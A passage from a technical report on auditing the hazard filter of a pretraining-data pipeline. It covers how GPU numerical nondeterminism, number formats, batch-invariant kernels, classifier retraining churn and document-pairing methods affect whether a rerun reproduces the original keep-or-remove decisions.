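| Kasa and colleagues: 95% limit after no flips in fp32 | 0.0013% | 460 |
| Khatri: all changes of format and batch size on fixed text | 0.076% | 26,000 |
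| Khatri: batch size alone, in bf16 | 0.143% | 49,000 |
| Formula, with BERT's largest change from fp32 to bf16 | 0.2% | 67,000 |
| Kasa and colleagues: threshold decisions, fp32 to bf16 | 3.077% | 1.06 million |

Most of this wide range comes from the number format. If both runs use fp32, these figures suggest at most a few hundred flips. If either run uses bf16, tens of thousands would be unsurprising even if nobody made a mistake. An auditor who doesn't know which format the original run used can't tell whether 50,000 flips come from ordinary rounding or a fault.

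The denominator also changes how serious the result looks. The 26,000 flips are 0.076% of the escalated documents but only 0.006% of all the web documents.

The main-text weak filter used the classifier only on the annealing data, so the 34.5 million figure doesn't apply to it. The blocklist escalated about 8.3 million documents in that data. At a rate of 0.076%, about 6,300 of them would flip, which could also change the choice of replacement documents.

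## Making classifier scores repeatable and what it costs

A developer can prevent most of these flips, but usually only by preparing for them before the original run. If only the auditor adopts a remedy, the rerun becomes repeatable but doesn't recover the original scores, so the auditor may still disagree with the developer about some documents. When Kasa and colleagues switched a GPT-2 classifier from ordinary to batch-invariant routines in bf16, keeping the batch size the same, raw outputs moved by up to 0.219 and 2 of 64 predictions changed.

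### Replaying the original batches

The most direct remedy is to score the documents in the same batches as before, on the same GPU model and software. To make this possible, the developer has to log which documents were in each batch, in what order and with how much padding. At 8 bytes per document, a log for the 34.5 million escalated web documents in Deep Ignorance would take about 276 megabytes. Without a log, the auditor can't reconstruct batches that depended on which parallel worker was free.

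If a document is missing, the auditor can replace it with filler text of the same length. This doesn't change the other documents' scores in fp32 or bf16, but it can in an 8-bit classifier unless the developer fixed the quantization scale before the run and saved it. When Kasa and colleagues swapped the other documents in a batch, raw outputs moved by up to 0.774 with a per-batch scale but stayed bit-for-bit identical with a fixed one. An auditor can't add a fixed scale afterwards, because it would round the numbers differently from the original run.

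Replay also requires routines that give identical results for identical inputs, and a few don't. In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) ran one prompt by itself several times on an H100 and got different text. They traced the differences to the default attention routine in Nvidia's cuDNN library. When they turned that routine off, every run matched.

A developer who would rather not log batches can give them all the same shape, with a fixed number of documents padded to one of a few set lengths. The GPU software then always chooses the same routine. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that scores then repeat as long as the routine gives a document the same result at any position in the batch, which many fast routines already do. BlockLock uses fixed shapes for text generation and takes only 0.5–0.8% longer than ordinary batching. Scores are no longer guaranteed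 to match if the auditor has to change the batch size, for example because a GPU has less memory.

### Running in fp32

Using fp32 makes the differences caused by the order of addition far smaller, though the order can still vary. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, compared a small language model's top-ranked next token when it processed a text alone and in a batch of 32. Of 32,640 predictions, 320 changed in bf16, 45 in fp16 and none in fp32. They say fp32 takes roughly twice the memory and computation.

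An auditor benefits from fp32 only if the original run used it too, because changing the format between runs causes flips of its own.

The developer also has to check which format the GPU used. The default attention routine in vLLM, a popular program for running language models, doesn't support fp32. According to the documentation for MTEB's *vllm wrapper*, which connects vLLM to a benchmark for text-embedding models, vLLM therefore runs fp32 models in fp16 by default, and overriding this makes them very slow. Even when a model is set to fp32, Nvidia GPUs often carry out its multiplications in a format called TF32, which keeps about as many digits as fp16.

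A test for batch invariance has to cover the full range of document lengths. In bf16, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batch size made no difference to their measurements on 512-token texts, but batches of 8 or 16 changed more than half of their measurements on 384-token texts. A developer who tested only 512-token texts would wrongly conclude that the classifier was batch-invariant.

### Fixing the order of addition

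A GPU carries out each operation by running small programs called kernels. A batch-invariant kernel adds up a document's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines describes how to write such kernels for the three operations in a language model that involve long sums.

Normalization rescales the list of numbers that represents each token, which requires a sum over the list. When the batch is small, an ordinary kernel may split that sum among several cores, but the batch-invariant version always computes each sum on a single core, which leaves some cores idle.

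In matrix multiplication, every output number is a sum of products. The kernel divides the output into rectangular tiles, and one core calculates all the sums in a tile. For small batches, ordinary software may split each sum across several cores or switch to a hardware instruction that adds in a different order. The batch-invariant version uses the same tile size and instruction for every batch size. Thinking Machines' version was about 20% slower than Nvidia's standard library.

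Attention combines information from different tokens, so its sums run over the length of the text. When a kernel splits such a sum, it usually chooses the number of pieces that will keep the GPU busy, and that number depends on the batch. Fixing the size of the pieces removes this dependence. For example, a sum over 1,000 tokens is then always split into three pieces of 256 and one of 232. Fixing the size matters most for text generators, which add one token at a time and process each new token against all the earlier ones. ModernBERT processes all the tokens in a chunk together, which normally gives the GPU enough work without splitting the sums.

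If both runs use the same batch-invariant kernels, the auditor can choose any batch size and doesn't need a batch log. The slowdown depends on the software and the task. Thinking Machines had a model with 8 billion parameters write 1,000 responses of about 100 tokens each, which took 26 seconds with ordinary kernels, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds after an improvement to attention. Kasa and colleagues tested classifiers, which are closer to a hazard filter. Batch-invariant multiplication added almost no latency for single documents and raised it to 1.3 to 1.5 times the usual level for large batches. In both fp32 and bf16, it made the scores of all 64 test documents identical across batch sizes.

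Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) reduced the overhead further in *Detent*. They observed that many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and that scores change because the software picks a different kernel for each batch. Detent fixes the choice of kernels before the run. The auditor needs the developer's exact settings, because the scores are guaranteed to repeat only if those settings stay the same.

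| Test | Task | Time compared with an ordinary run |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | text generation | 1.6–2.1 times |
| Kasa and colleagues | classification in large batches | 1.3–1.5 times |
| Xin and colleagues, vLLM's batch-invariant mode | text generation | 2.83–10.3 times |
| Xin and colleagues, Detent | text generation | 1.04–1.17 times |
| Qi and colleagues, fixed batch shape | text generation | 1.005–1.008 times |

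If classification accounted for all 2,880 processor-hours of the Deep Ignorance filtering run, making it 1.3 to 1.5 times slower would add 860 to 1,440 processor-hours, or 6–9% of the time needed to train one model.

### Support in vLLM

Few developers will write their own kernels, so most will depend on existing software. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance* page, the software's batch-invariant mode is still in beta and runs on Nvidia GPUs from the A100 generation onwards and on some AMD and Intel processors. The page lists dozens of tested models, all of which generate text. The list doesn't include ModernBERT or any other encoder, a type of model that reads text but doesn't generate it.

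vLLM can run encoders. vLLM's *Supported Models* page includes them, and vLLM's *Pooling Models* page explains how to use BERT-like models as classifiers, though it describes this support as mainly a convenience and promises no gain in speed. A developer could therefore try the batch-invariant mode on a ModernBERT classifier, but would have to test whether it works. Another option is to run the classifier directly in PyTorch with the kernels that Thinking Machines released, which replace PyTorch's own.

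vLLM's *Reproducibility* page describes a simpler setting for jobs that don't serve live users. It makes the grouping of documents into batches repeatable, so if the auditor submits the same documents in the same order, the original batches can be replayed without a log. With either setting, vLLM guarantees the same results only on the same hardware and the same vLLM version.

### Recomputing documents near the threshold

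A developer can also score every document quickly, then rescore only those within a chosen margin of the threshold. The second pass uses a slower reference setting, such as fp32 with one document at a time, and its scores are final. If the quick and reference scores never differ by more than the margin, every document outside it is already on the same side of the threshold as its reference score would put it. Two runs with different batch sizes would therefore make the same decisions, as long as the reference scores repeat.

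Kasa and colleagues tried this with a GPT-2 classifier of film reviews, using bf16 in batches of 32 for the quick pass. They rescored the reviews for which the two classes had nearly equal probabilities, which covered 22% of 1,274 held-out reviews and caught all 44 changed labels. They also tried a rule closer to a hazard filter's, rescoring reviews with scores near a fixed threshold of 0.8. This covered 4% of the reviews and caught 18 of 21 changed decisions. Both samples of changes are small, and even catching 44 out of 44 is compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 7%.

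For Deep Ignorance, a margin of 0.1 logits on each side of the threshold would be more than three times the largest change that Kasa and colleagues saw in BERT between fp32 and bf16. At the rough density estimated earlier (6.9% of escalated documents per logit unit), about 1.4% of escalated documents, or some 480,000, would need rescoring. If rescoring each one took ten times as long as scoring it in the quick pass, the classifier's total time would rise by about 14%.

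The auditor can't use this method to recover decisions that the original run based on quick scores alone. Rescoring can still show which flipped documents lie far from the threshold, where rounding is unlikely to have caused the flip.

### Using a different GPU model

Batch-invariant kernels can still give different scores on different GPU models. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that standard software chooses different kernels for each GPU model. The second is that most multiplication takes place in tensor cores, special units whose rounding Nvidia doesn't document and has changed between generations.

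*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents LayerCast, which reduces the problem by storing a model's weights in 16 bits but doing all the calculations in fp32. The order of addition still varies between GPUs, but the resulting differences are tiny. ReproFuse, which Cooper and colleagues introduced in September 2026, also keeps the order fixed. It avoids tensor cores and uses an instruction whose result an international standard specifies to the last bit. It splits each sum according to the sizes of the matrices alone.

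Cooper and colleagues tested LayerCast and ReproFuse on three Nvidia GPUs, the A100, L40S and H100. ReproFuse gave identical results on all three GPUs in all seven test multiplications, and LayerCast did in none. They then had three language models answer questions from four benchmarks. With ordinary bf16, between 31% and 100% of the answers differed between GPUs, depending on the model and benchmark. With LayerCast, at most 0.51% did. With ReproFuse, one answer differed in the whole test, because ReproFuse doesn't control attention and the H100 used a different attention kernel.

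A hazard filter depends on how far a score moves, so the shift in the gap between a model's top two outputs is the more useful measurement. The table applies Cooper and colleagues' median shifts to the 34.5 million escalated documents, using the same rough density.

| Method | Median shift | Estimated flips |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bf16 | 0.063 | 150,000 |
| LayerCast, H100 against the other GPUs | 0.000036 | 86 |
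| ReproFuse, H100 against the other GPUs | 0.0000079 | 19 |

These shifts come from text generators with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the average shift may be well above the median, so only the orders of magnitude are informative. Nearly all of the improvement comes from calculating in fp32.

ReproFuse generated text 1.17 to 3.1 times faster than LayerCast. A classifier processes large blocks of tokens, and on these ReproFuse's multiplications took about 5.6 times as long as the same kernels with TF32. ReproFuse's multiplications ran at about 85% of the speed of Nvidia's fp32 kernels, so it would add little cost for a developer who already uses true fp32.

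Cooper and colleagues also found that a change in the prompt can look like a hardware effect. The prompt template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so tests that ran past midnight gave the model different prompts on different GPUs. This made up to 37.6% of the results appear to depend on the hardware. The same could happen in a hazard filter that uses a prompted chat model.

If the original run used ordinary bf16 and its GPU model is no longer available, none of these remedies will recover the scores. Cooper and colleagues mention Hawkeye, a 2026 system that imitates the tensor cores of three Nvidia generations on ordinary processors. It is about ten times slower, which might be acceptable for a sample of documents near the threshold. The auditor would also have to know the order in which the original kernels added the numbers. If the original run used true fp32, a different GPU should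 cause few flips.

### Whether to require exact scores

Thinking Machines argues that engineers should track down small numerical differences instead of loosening their tests until they pass. The slowdown from making scores repeatable is shrinking, which supports this view. A hazard filter also runs offline, so slowing it down doesn't keep users waiting.

Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) argue against batch-invariant kernels in *LLM-42*. In their test of a text-generation service, throughput fell by 56% when a single request needed repeatable output, because every other request in the batch had to use the slow kernels too. That objection is weak for a hazard filter, where every document needs a repeatable score. Their more serious objection is that someone has to write and maintain a second set of kernels and tune them for each model and type of hardware. The lowest costs in the table come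 from text generators, and a developer with a ModernBERT classifier would have to do much of this work alone.

Auditors can reasonably expect developers to log their batches or fix the batch shape, and to record the number format that the GPU actually used. These steps add very little overhead and don't require new kernels. Auditors can also reasonably ask for fp32, at least for documents near the threshold, because the classifier is small and the change could prevent tens of thousands of flips. Requiring identical scores on every GPU model is much harder to justify, because it might prevent only a few dozen more flips, all in documents whose scores barely favored either keeping or removing them.

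## Rebuilding the blocklist and classifier when the originals are missing

An auditor who has the original blocklist and classifier only needs to run them. If the developer kept just the recipe (the prompts, training data and settings), the auditor must first build a new filter, which can cause far more mismatch than rounding does. Two classifiers trained from the same recipe are different models, and they often disagree on several percent of documents. Kasa and colleagues compared each trained classifier with itself under different settings, which doesn't measure this disagreement.

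### How O'Brien and colleagues made their filter

O'Brien and colleagues started with two sets of biology papers from the makers of WMDP, a public test of weapons-related knowledge. One set contains 24,453 papers on hazardous topics, and researchers have to apply for access to it. The other contains 66,360 papers on general biology.

To make the blocklist, Llama 3.3 70B, a language model from Meta, processed 15,231 of the hazardous papers and listed the technical terms in each that would be rare in ordinary text. The same model then assessed each term separately for relevance to biological risk. A frequency rule with a cut-off of 0.4 limited the list to terms that were common enough in the hazardous papers relative to the general ones.

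The paper gives two conflicting descriptions of this rule. It first defines the ratio as the percentage of hazardous papers containing the term, divided by the number of general papers containing it, but then explains that hazardous papers account for at least 40% of each term's occurrences. Suppose a term appears in 152 hazardous papers (1% of them) and 200 general ones. Its ratio is 1/200, or 0.005, under the first definition, so it fails, but 152/352, or 43%, under the second, so it passes.

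The classifier's training set had three parts.

| Part of the training set | Hazardous | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Documents with existing labels | 15,231 | 59,041 |
| Rewrites by a Llama model | 45,801 | 18,575 |
| Web documents labelled by Llama 3.3 70B | 6,485 | 53,051 |
| Total | 67,517 | 130,667 |

The rewrites turned papers into lectures, exams and articles so that the classifier would recognise hazardous material in other forms. In one place the paper names Llama 3.1 8B as the model that wrote them, and in another it names Llama 3.3 70B. The web documents came from a pool of about 75,000 that the blocklist had escalated, and the rest of the pool was set aside for validation and testing. Llama models wrote or labelled about 63% of the training set.

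O'Brien and colleagues then trained ModernBERT-Large for one epoch in fp32, with a seed of 42 and 64 documents per update, for a total of about 3,100 updates. After training, they set the threshold based on the share of the annealing data it removed.

Each step depends on the ones before it. A different blocklist would escalate different web documents for Llama to label, different labels would produce a different classifier, and a different classifier would need a different threshold. Remaking the filter would also take more computation than running it. By the paper's estimates, the rewriting, labelling and training took about 1.8 × 10²⁰ operations, 2.4 times as many as filtering both datasets.

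### Why generated text is hard to reproduce

A classifier gives each chunk a single score, but a language model picks one token at a time and adds each to the input for the next pick. In greedy generation, which uses no random sampling, it always picks the highest-scoring of roughly 100,000 tokens. If rounding reverses the order of two nearly tied top tokens even once, all the text after that point can change.

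Thinking Machines had a large Qwen model answer the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy generation and got 80 distinct answers. The most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical until the 103rd token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 answers were the same.

Khatri found that changing the batch size in bf16 changed the first generated token for 2.1% of texts, and by token 20 the two runs had diverged on 25%. In fp16 the figures were 0.4% and 3.6%. In fp32 the runs did not diverge on any of the 5,610 texts tested per model. The 2.1% is about 15 times the rate at which the probes' yes-or-no verdicts changed (0.14%).

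Longer answers have more chances to diverge between runs. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the hardware and batch size altered the length of one reasoning model's answers by up to 9,000 tokens. A developer who lets a labelling model reason before it answers would face the same problem.

Batch-invariant kernels don't guarantee the same classifier scores or generated text on a different GPU. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) sent identical requests to the same batch-invariant server on two Nvidia GPUs of the same generation. The generated tokens differed in about 58% of calls in the main tests, but accuracy differed by at most one percentage point, and all nine rechecked conclusions still held.

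### What this means for the blocklist and labels

If Llama ran in bf16 and diverged at Khatri's rate, about 3,800 of the 15,231 term lists would differ by token 20, which is a few terms into each list. The combined blocklist would change much less, because some lists would contain the same terms in a different order, and Llama would probably still extract a common term from some of the many papers that use it.

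Terms that occur in a single paper are the most likely to disappear. The printed sample includes "opaltm 7-color manual ihc kit", which hardly any web page contains, so losing it would change very little. Losing a common term such as "bioinformatics" would matter far more, and one changed answer in Llama's second pass could remove it. A university page that mentions "bioinformatics" and "phage library" would then have only one blocked term, so it would go straight into the corpus under the "two or more" rule.

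The labels should be easier to reproduce, because Llama answered each request with only a 0 or a 1. If Khatri's two bf16 rates applied to the 75,000 web documents, between about 100 and 1,600 labels would change. This is only a rough estimate, because the rates come from smaller models on other tasks.

For an outsider, missing instructions are a bigger obstacle than rounding. O'Brien and colleagues removed the worked examples from the published extraction prompt and the list of hazardous topics from the other two prompts, and they don't give the sampling settings. Even the full extraction prompt wouldn't determine every term. Its instructions are to leave out words that the pandemic made common, such as "coronavirus", yet "coronaviruses" is on the blocklist.

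### Retraining with the same seed

If the developer kept the training documents and labels but lost the classifier, retraining with the recorded seed helps but doesn't guarantee the same result. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) lists what the seed controls for RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT: the order of the training data, which neurons the program randomly switches off during training, and the starting values of the new layer that produces the classification.

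The seed doesn't control the order in which a GPU adds numbers. That order rarely varies between identical scoring runs, but training also works backwards through the network to calculate how to adjust each weight. According to Thinking Machines, this backward step in a common attention routine is one of the few places where a program runs much slower if it avoids shared totals, which parallel threads add to in whatever order they finish. Two training runs on the same machine can therefore round differently, and the differences build up because each update starts from the weights left by the previous one.

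Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained an image classifier twice with identical settings except for one starting weight, which they changed by the smallest possible amount. After three epochs, one version was 41% accurate and the other 31%, though both ended near 90%. In a larger test, they trained 100 classifiers that differed only in the rounding of Nvidia's cuDNN library. Pairs of these classifiers disagreed on 10.5% of images, compared with 10.7% when the starting weights, data order and everything else varied too.

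*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (Bhojanapalli, Wilber and colleagues, 2021) found a smaller effect. Image classifiers retrained with the same starting weights and data order never disagreed when trained on CPUs, but disagreed on 3.7% of images when trained on GPUs. *What Remains Without Leaking Test Labels?* (2026) repeated the training of six kinds of anomaly detector on a GPU with a fixed seed, and only one kind came out bit-for-bit identical.

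These models were trained from scratch, many of them over hundreds of epochs. ModernBERT starts each run from the same pretrained weights and trains for only one epoch, so two runs with the same seed may diverge less, but none of these studies tested this.

Some classifiers can be retrained exactly. When Khatri retrained hundreds of small probes on stored inputs with the same seed, every accuracy figure matched. According to *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025), logistic regression and support vector machines give the same classifier whenever the training data are the same. For neural networks, developers can often turn on deterministic routines. Summers and Dinneen report that doing so in cuDNN reduces speed by about 15%, a minor slowdown for a classifier that trains for one epoch. An auditor would still need the same GPU model and software.

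### How often retrained classifiers disagree

Researchers call this disagreement "churn", meaning the share of items on which two models trained by the same procedure give different answers. Bhojanapalli and colleagues show that churn can't exceed the sum of the two models' error rates, because at least one model must be wrong wherever they disagree. Two classifiers with 5% error rates can therefore disagree on 0% to 10% of items.

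The closest published case to a hazard filter is a toxic-comment classifier that Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) trained 40 times in *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, changing only the seed. They kept the 35 versions that performed about as well as a published model. Pairs of these versions disagreed on 8.3% of texts on average, and at least one version disagreed with the others on 34.2% of texts, including some on which all the human raters had agreed. Several of the test sets were designed to be difficult, so these rates are probably too high for ordinary web pages. They may be more accurate for escalated documents, which are also harder than average.

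Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025) found in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* that churn depends heavily on the task. They trained RoBERTa-large with five seeds on a range of language tests. Pairs of classifiers disagreed on 1.9% of film-review sentences, but on 28% of items in a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Larger training sets tended to reduce the disagreement, though not reliably.

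Regenerated labels would add to the churn. In *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, Prastalo and Jablonka (2026) trained pairs of chemistry classifiers on different random samples of the same data, which is a much bigger change than a few hundred new labels.

| Study | Task | What differed between trainings | Disagreement between two classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
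| Bhojanapalli and colleagues | images | GPU rounding | 3.7% |
| Summers and Dinneen | images | GPU rounding | 10.5% |
| Zhou and colleagues | film reviews | seed | 1.9% |
| Gomez and colleagues | toxic comments | seed | 8.3% |
| Prastalo and Jablonka | chemistry | training sample | 8.0–21.8% |

Of the 34.5 million escalated web documents in Deep Ignorance, about 660,000 would flip at a rate of 1.9% and about 2.9 million at 8.3%. Khatri's overall rate for rounding alone gave 26,000 flips.

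Most of this doesn't show up in overall accuracy. The chemistry classifiers differed by only 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points in accuracy. *TabiBERT* (2025) trained a Turkish ModernBERT-type model with five seeds, and its average scores on two groups of tasks varied by only about 0.1 points. But retraining occasionally fails outright. In *Persuasion Index* (2026), one of ten RoBERTa classifiers trained on the same dataset didn't correctly identify any positive examples.

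### Labelling models that only a service provides

Meta lets users download the weights of Llama 3.3 70B, so a developer can store a copy for the auditor. If the labels came from a model that runs only on its provider's servers, nobody outside the company can generate them again once the provider withdraws the model.

The model can also change while its name stays the same. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) warns that providers may replace a model without notice. It also notes that OpenAI returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer to help users notice such changes. A developer should save these fingerprints, but the fingerprints can't be used to restore the old model.

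Even O'Brien and colleagues relied partly on a model offered only as a service, using Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write examples for the prompts they gave Llama. An auditor doesn't need Claude as long as those examples survive. Saved labels can also replace a withdrawn labelling model. The auditor can't confirm that the model produced them, but can check whether they are reasonable by asking experts or another model to label a sample.

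### Where a rerun should start

A rerun should start from the stored blocklist, classifier weights and threshold. These are small enough to store easily, since ModernBERT-Large is about 1.6 gigabytes in fp32 and the 6,178-term blocklist is well under a megabyte. As with the raw documents, the developer should give hashes of these files to an outside party.

To let the auditor check how the filter came about, the developer should also keep:

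- the complete prompts, with the examples and topic lists
- the terms Llama extracted from each paper and its second-pass answers
- the labelled web documents and the rewrites
- the split into training, validation and test sets
- the training code and settings

The auditor can then test each step on its stored input. For example, the frequency rule is simple counting, so it should give exactly the same blocklist from the same terms and papers.

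If the classifier is lost, the auditor can't assume that the original threshold of 0.0105 will work for a retrained one. Suppose the new classifier ranks every document in the same order but scores those near the threshold 0.5 logits lower. At the rough density estimated earlier (6.9% of escalated documents per logit unit), it would keep about 1.2 million web documents that the original removed. The auditor could choose a new threshold that removes the same share of the annealing data, but with 8.3% churn among the 8.3 million escalated annealing documents, about 350,000 of the 4.4 million removals would be documents that the original kept.

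A retrained filter is still useful for checking whether the recipe works. If it catches about as many hazardous test documents as the developer reported, and flags about as many harmless ones, the recipe is probably sound.

Retraining can also test a stored classifier that the auditor doesn't trust. Training one took O'Brien and colleagues about 8% as many operations as the full filtering run, so an auditor can feasibly train several with different seeds. Suppose five new classifiers disagree with each other on about 4% of a sample. The stored one is consistent with the recorded recipe if it also disagrees with them on about 4%, but if it disagrees on 15%, the developer probably used other labels or settings.

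Retraining the classifier also helps identify which decisions are likely to change between runs. Prastalo and Jablonka ranked items by how much one extra retraining changed their predictions, and the top 30% contained between 58% and 100% of the flips. An auditor could rank documents the same way and have experts read the top ones first. But without the original classifier, no amount of retraining can show whether the original filter removed a particular document or a later change to the output did.

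## Comparing the two outputs stage by stage

When the rerun has finished, the auditor has to match the documents in one run to those in the other. The two filtered corpora aren't enough for this. If a page is missing from one of them, the hazard filter or deduplication may have removed it, or the extraction tool may have found no text. The auditor therefore needs a list from each run of the documents that reached the hazard filter, with the decision on each one.

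### Pairing the documents

The most reliable way to pair documents is by an identifier from the source, such as the unique one each record has in a Common Crawl archive. One corpus on Hugging Face stores this identifier with each document, along with the archive file, the capture time and the size of the document's duplicate cluster.

In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) extracted text from the same Common Crawl pages with three tools, then put each version through the same filtering and deduplication. They paired pages across the outputs by record identifier and capture date. Of the pages that survived with at least one tool, only 39% survived with more than one. The tools format text differently, so pairing by hashes of the text would probably have matched far fewer pages.

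Some document identifiers work only within one run. *RedPajama-Data-v2*, which describes a public web corpus, gives the example "2018-43/0000/en_head.json.gz/0", which consists of a processed file's path and a document's position in that file. If a rerun drops one document near the start of the file, every later document moves up a place, and an auditor matching by identifier would pair each one with its neighbour from the original run.

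Without a shared identifier, the auditor can pair documents by a hash of their exact text, but this works only if every byte matches. A hash of normalized text tolerates small changes. In *SomaliWeb v1*, Dahir (2026) lowercased each document and collapsed repeated spaces before hashing it. Dahir calls this step "byte-exact" deduplication, so an auditor who relied on the name would skip the normalization and compute the wrong hash.

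The loosest method is to pool the documents from both runs, group near-duplicates into clusters, and treat each cluster as one document. This requires a rule for clusters with several members, such as counting a cluster as kept by a run if that run kept any of its members.

The choice of method can change the result completely. Suppose two runs process these five pages:

| Page | Text in the rerun | Original run | Rerun |
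|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | identical | keep | keep |
| Virology protocol | identical | remove | remove |
| Lecture notes on influenza | one extra space | keep | remove |
| Ebola article | a few readers' comments added | keep | remove |
| News agency story | near-copy from another site | keep | keep |

| Pairing method | Documents paired | Different decisions | Mismatch rate among paired documents |
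|---|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| Hash of exact text | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Hash of normalized text | 3 | 1 | 33% |
| Near-duplicate cluster | 5 | 2 | 40% |

The 0% and 50% disagreement rates are both correct because they are measured over different sets of pages. The runs agreed on every page whose text was identical, but disagreed on two of the four pages that shared an identifier.

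An auditor can get the most information by combining the methods. The auditor first pairs pages by source identifier, then compares the exact hashes within each pair. If the hashes match but the decisions differ, the pair is a decision flip, and the cause lies in the hazard filter. If the hashes differ, the auditor should look at extraction and cleaning first. The auditor can then use clusters to find swapped duplicates, like the agency story, among the leftover pages.

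Part of the difference that Li and colleagues measured probably comes from versions keeping different copies of nearly identical pages. They deduplicated each tool's output separately, so one version could keep a page while another kept its near-copy. When they pooled the three versions and deduplicated again, the pool lost 7–8% of its tokens.

### Finding differences with a tree of hashes

Changing a single character in a text changes its exact hash. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins with 185f8db3. NIST's *FIPS PUB 180*, the US government standard for these functions, describes this as intended behaviour. A mismatch therefore looks the same whether a page gained one space or became a different article.

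A list of SHA-256 hashes for the 410 million web documents in Deep Ignorance would take about 13 gigabytes. With a hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, two parties can find the differences between their outputs while exchanging much less data. Each run computes one hash per document from its identifier, text and filter decision, and sorts these hashes by identifier. It then hashes them in pairs, hashes the results in pairs, and continues until a single hash, the root, is left.

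If the two roots match, so do all the documents. If they don't, the auditor compares the two hashes below the root and follows only the branches that differ. To find one changed document among 410 million, the auditor goes down 29 levels and compares 59 hashes, about 2 kilobytes of data. *The Computer System Trail* (2026) describes the same method for finding out-of-date entries in copies of a database. More differences require more comparisons, but even 26,000 scattered ones would take only about 800,000 hashes, or 25 megabytes. Each side still has to read all its own documents once to build the tree.

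Every page needs a fixed place in the tree. Suppose a developer hashes whole output files of 10,000 pages each, and the rerun drops one page from the first file. One page from each later file then moves into the previous file, and every file's hash changes. Hugging Face's *Xet documentation* describes the same problem with fixed-size chunks of data, where one insertion shifts all the later boundaries. The developer can avoid this by keeping a place in the tree for each removed page and marking it as removed.

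The classifier's scores shouldn't go into these hashes. With bf16, a different batch size could change the last digits of many scores, and the roots would differ even if every decision was the same in both runs. It is better to store the scores separately and compare them as numbers.

### Which way the documents differ

A single mismatch rate combines two kinds of error. The original run may have let hazardous text into training by keeping a document that the rerun removes, or excluded harmless text by removing a document that the rerun keeps. The table shows invented counts for a million documents that entered both runs with the same text.

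| | Rerun keeps | Rerun removes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original run kept | 949,700 | 300 | 950,000 |
| Original run removed | 500 | 49,500 | 50,000 |
| Total | 950,200 | 49,800 | 1,000,000 |

The auditor can calculate several rates from these counts:

| Rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Overall mismatch, as a share of compared documents | 800 / 1,000,000 | 0.08% |
| Possible missed hazards, as a share of the rerun's removals | 300 / 49,800 | 0.60% |
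| Possible missed hazards, as a share of documents the original run kept | 300 / 950,000 | 0.03% |
| Possible over-removals, as a share of the original run's removals | 500 / 50,000 | 1.00% |

The 300 possible missed hazards matter most for safety, but the rerun may have flagged them wrongly. Many could be harmless articles that scored just above the threshold. Experts can read all 300, starting with those that scored highest in the rerun.

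The removal totals differ by only 200 documents, although the runs disagreed on 800. Kasa and colleagues therefore counted flips document by document.

The balance between the two kinds of error can also help identify a cause. If both runs use the same number format, rounding should produce roughly as many flips in one direction as in the other. With 800 independent flips, the auditor would expect about 400 in each direction, with a standard deviation of 14. A split of 300 to 500 is far too uneven for rounding alone, so the auditor should look for a systematic cause, such as a slightly lower threshold in the original run.

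Pages whose text changed, and pages that reached only one of the runs, need separate counts.

### Replaying one stage at a time

A difference in the final corpus can come from any stage, and later stages can hide or reverse an earlier effect. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) compares several extraction tools, including jusText, which drops pages without enough common words. jusText initially keeps fewer pages than two of the other tools, but retains a higher proportion of useful text after filtering and deduplication. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, jusText still had the least text at the end, with 124 billion tokens against 193 billion for resiliparse. The two studies measured different things, but an auditor couldn't infer from a final total what the extraction tool did.

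Comparing document counts after each stage can help locate where a rerun diverged from the original. Dahir's pipeline started with 1,372,052 documents and had 1,182,360 left after exact deduplication, 1,080,040 after cleaning, 1,077,804 after the language check, 963,908 after near-duplicate removal and 819,322 after a quality filter. If a rerun matched the first three counts but not the one after the language check, that check would be the most likely source of the difference.

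Matching document counts are weaker evidence than matching documents. Dahir's quality filter removes the lowest-scoring 15% of documents, so a rerun with a broken scoring program would keep the same number of documents but the wrong ones.

Comparing hashes is a stricter test. *Formal Definition and Implementation of Reproducibility Tenets for Computational Workflows* (2024) proposes a hash tree for each step of a workflow. The auditor compares the root hashes step by step until they differ. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) applies a similar idea to model training. The trainer and the auditor each save hashes of the model at regular intervals, then repeatedly halve the range to find where the hashes first differ.

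A binary search for the first stage where the two runs differ works only if the difference persists through every later stage. In a data pipeline, a difference can disappear, for example if deduplication drops the page whose text had changed. The pipeline has only a few stages, so the auditor can compare the two runs at every stage.

Comparing the outputs stage by stage shows where the runs first differ, but every later stage receives different input and may differ for that reason alone. In a stage replay, the auditor reruns one stage on its stored input from the original run, so earlier differences don't carry over. If the new output matches the stored output, the stage works as recorded.

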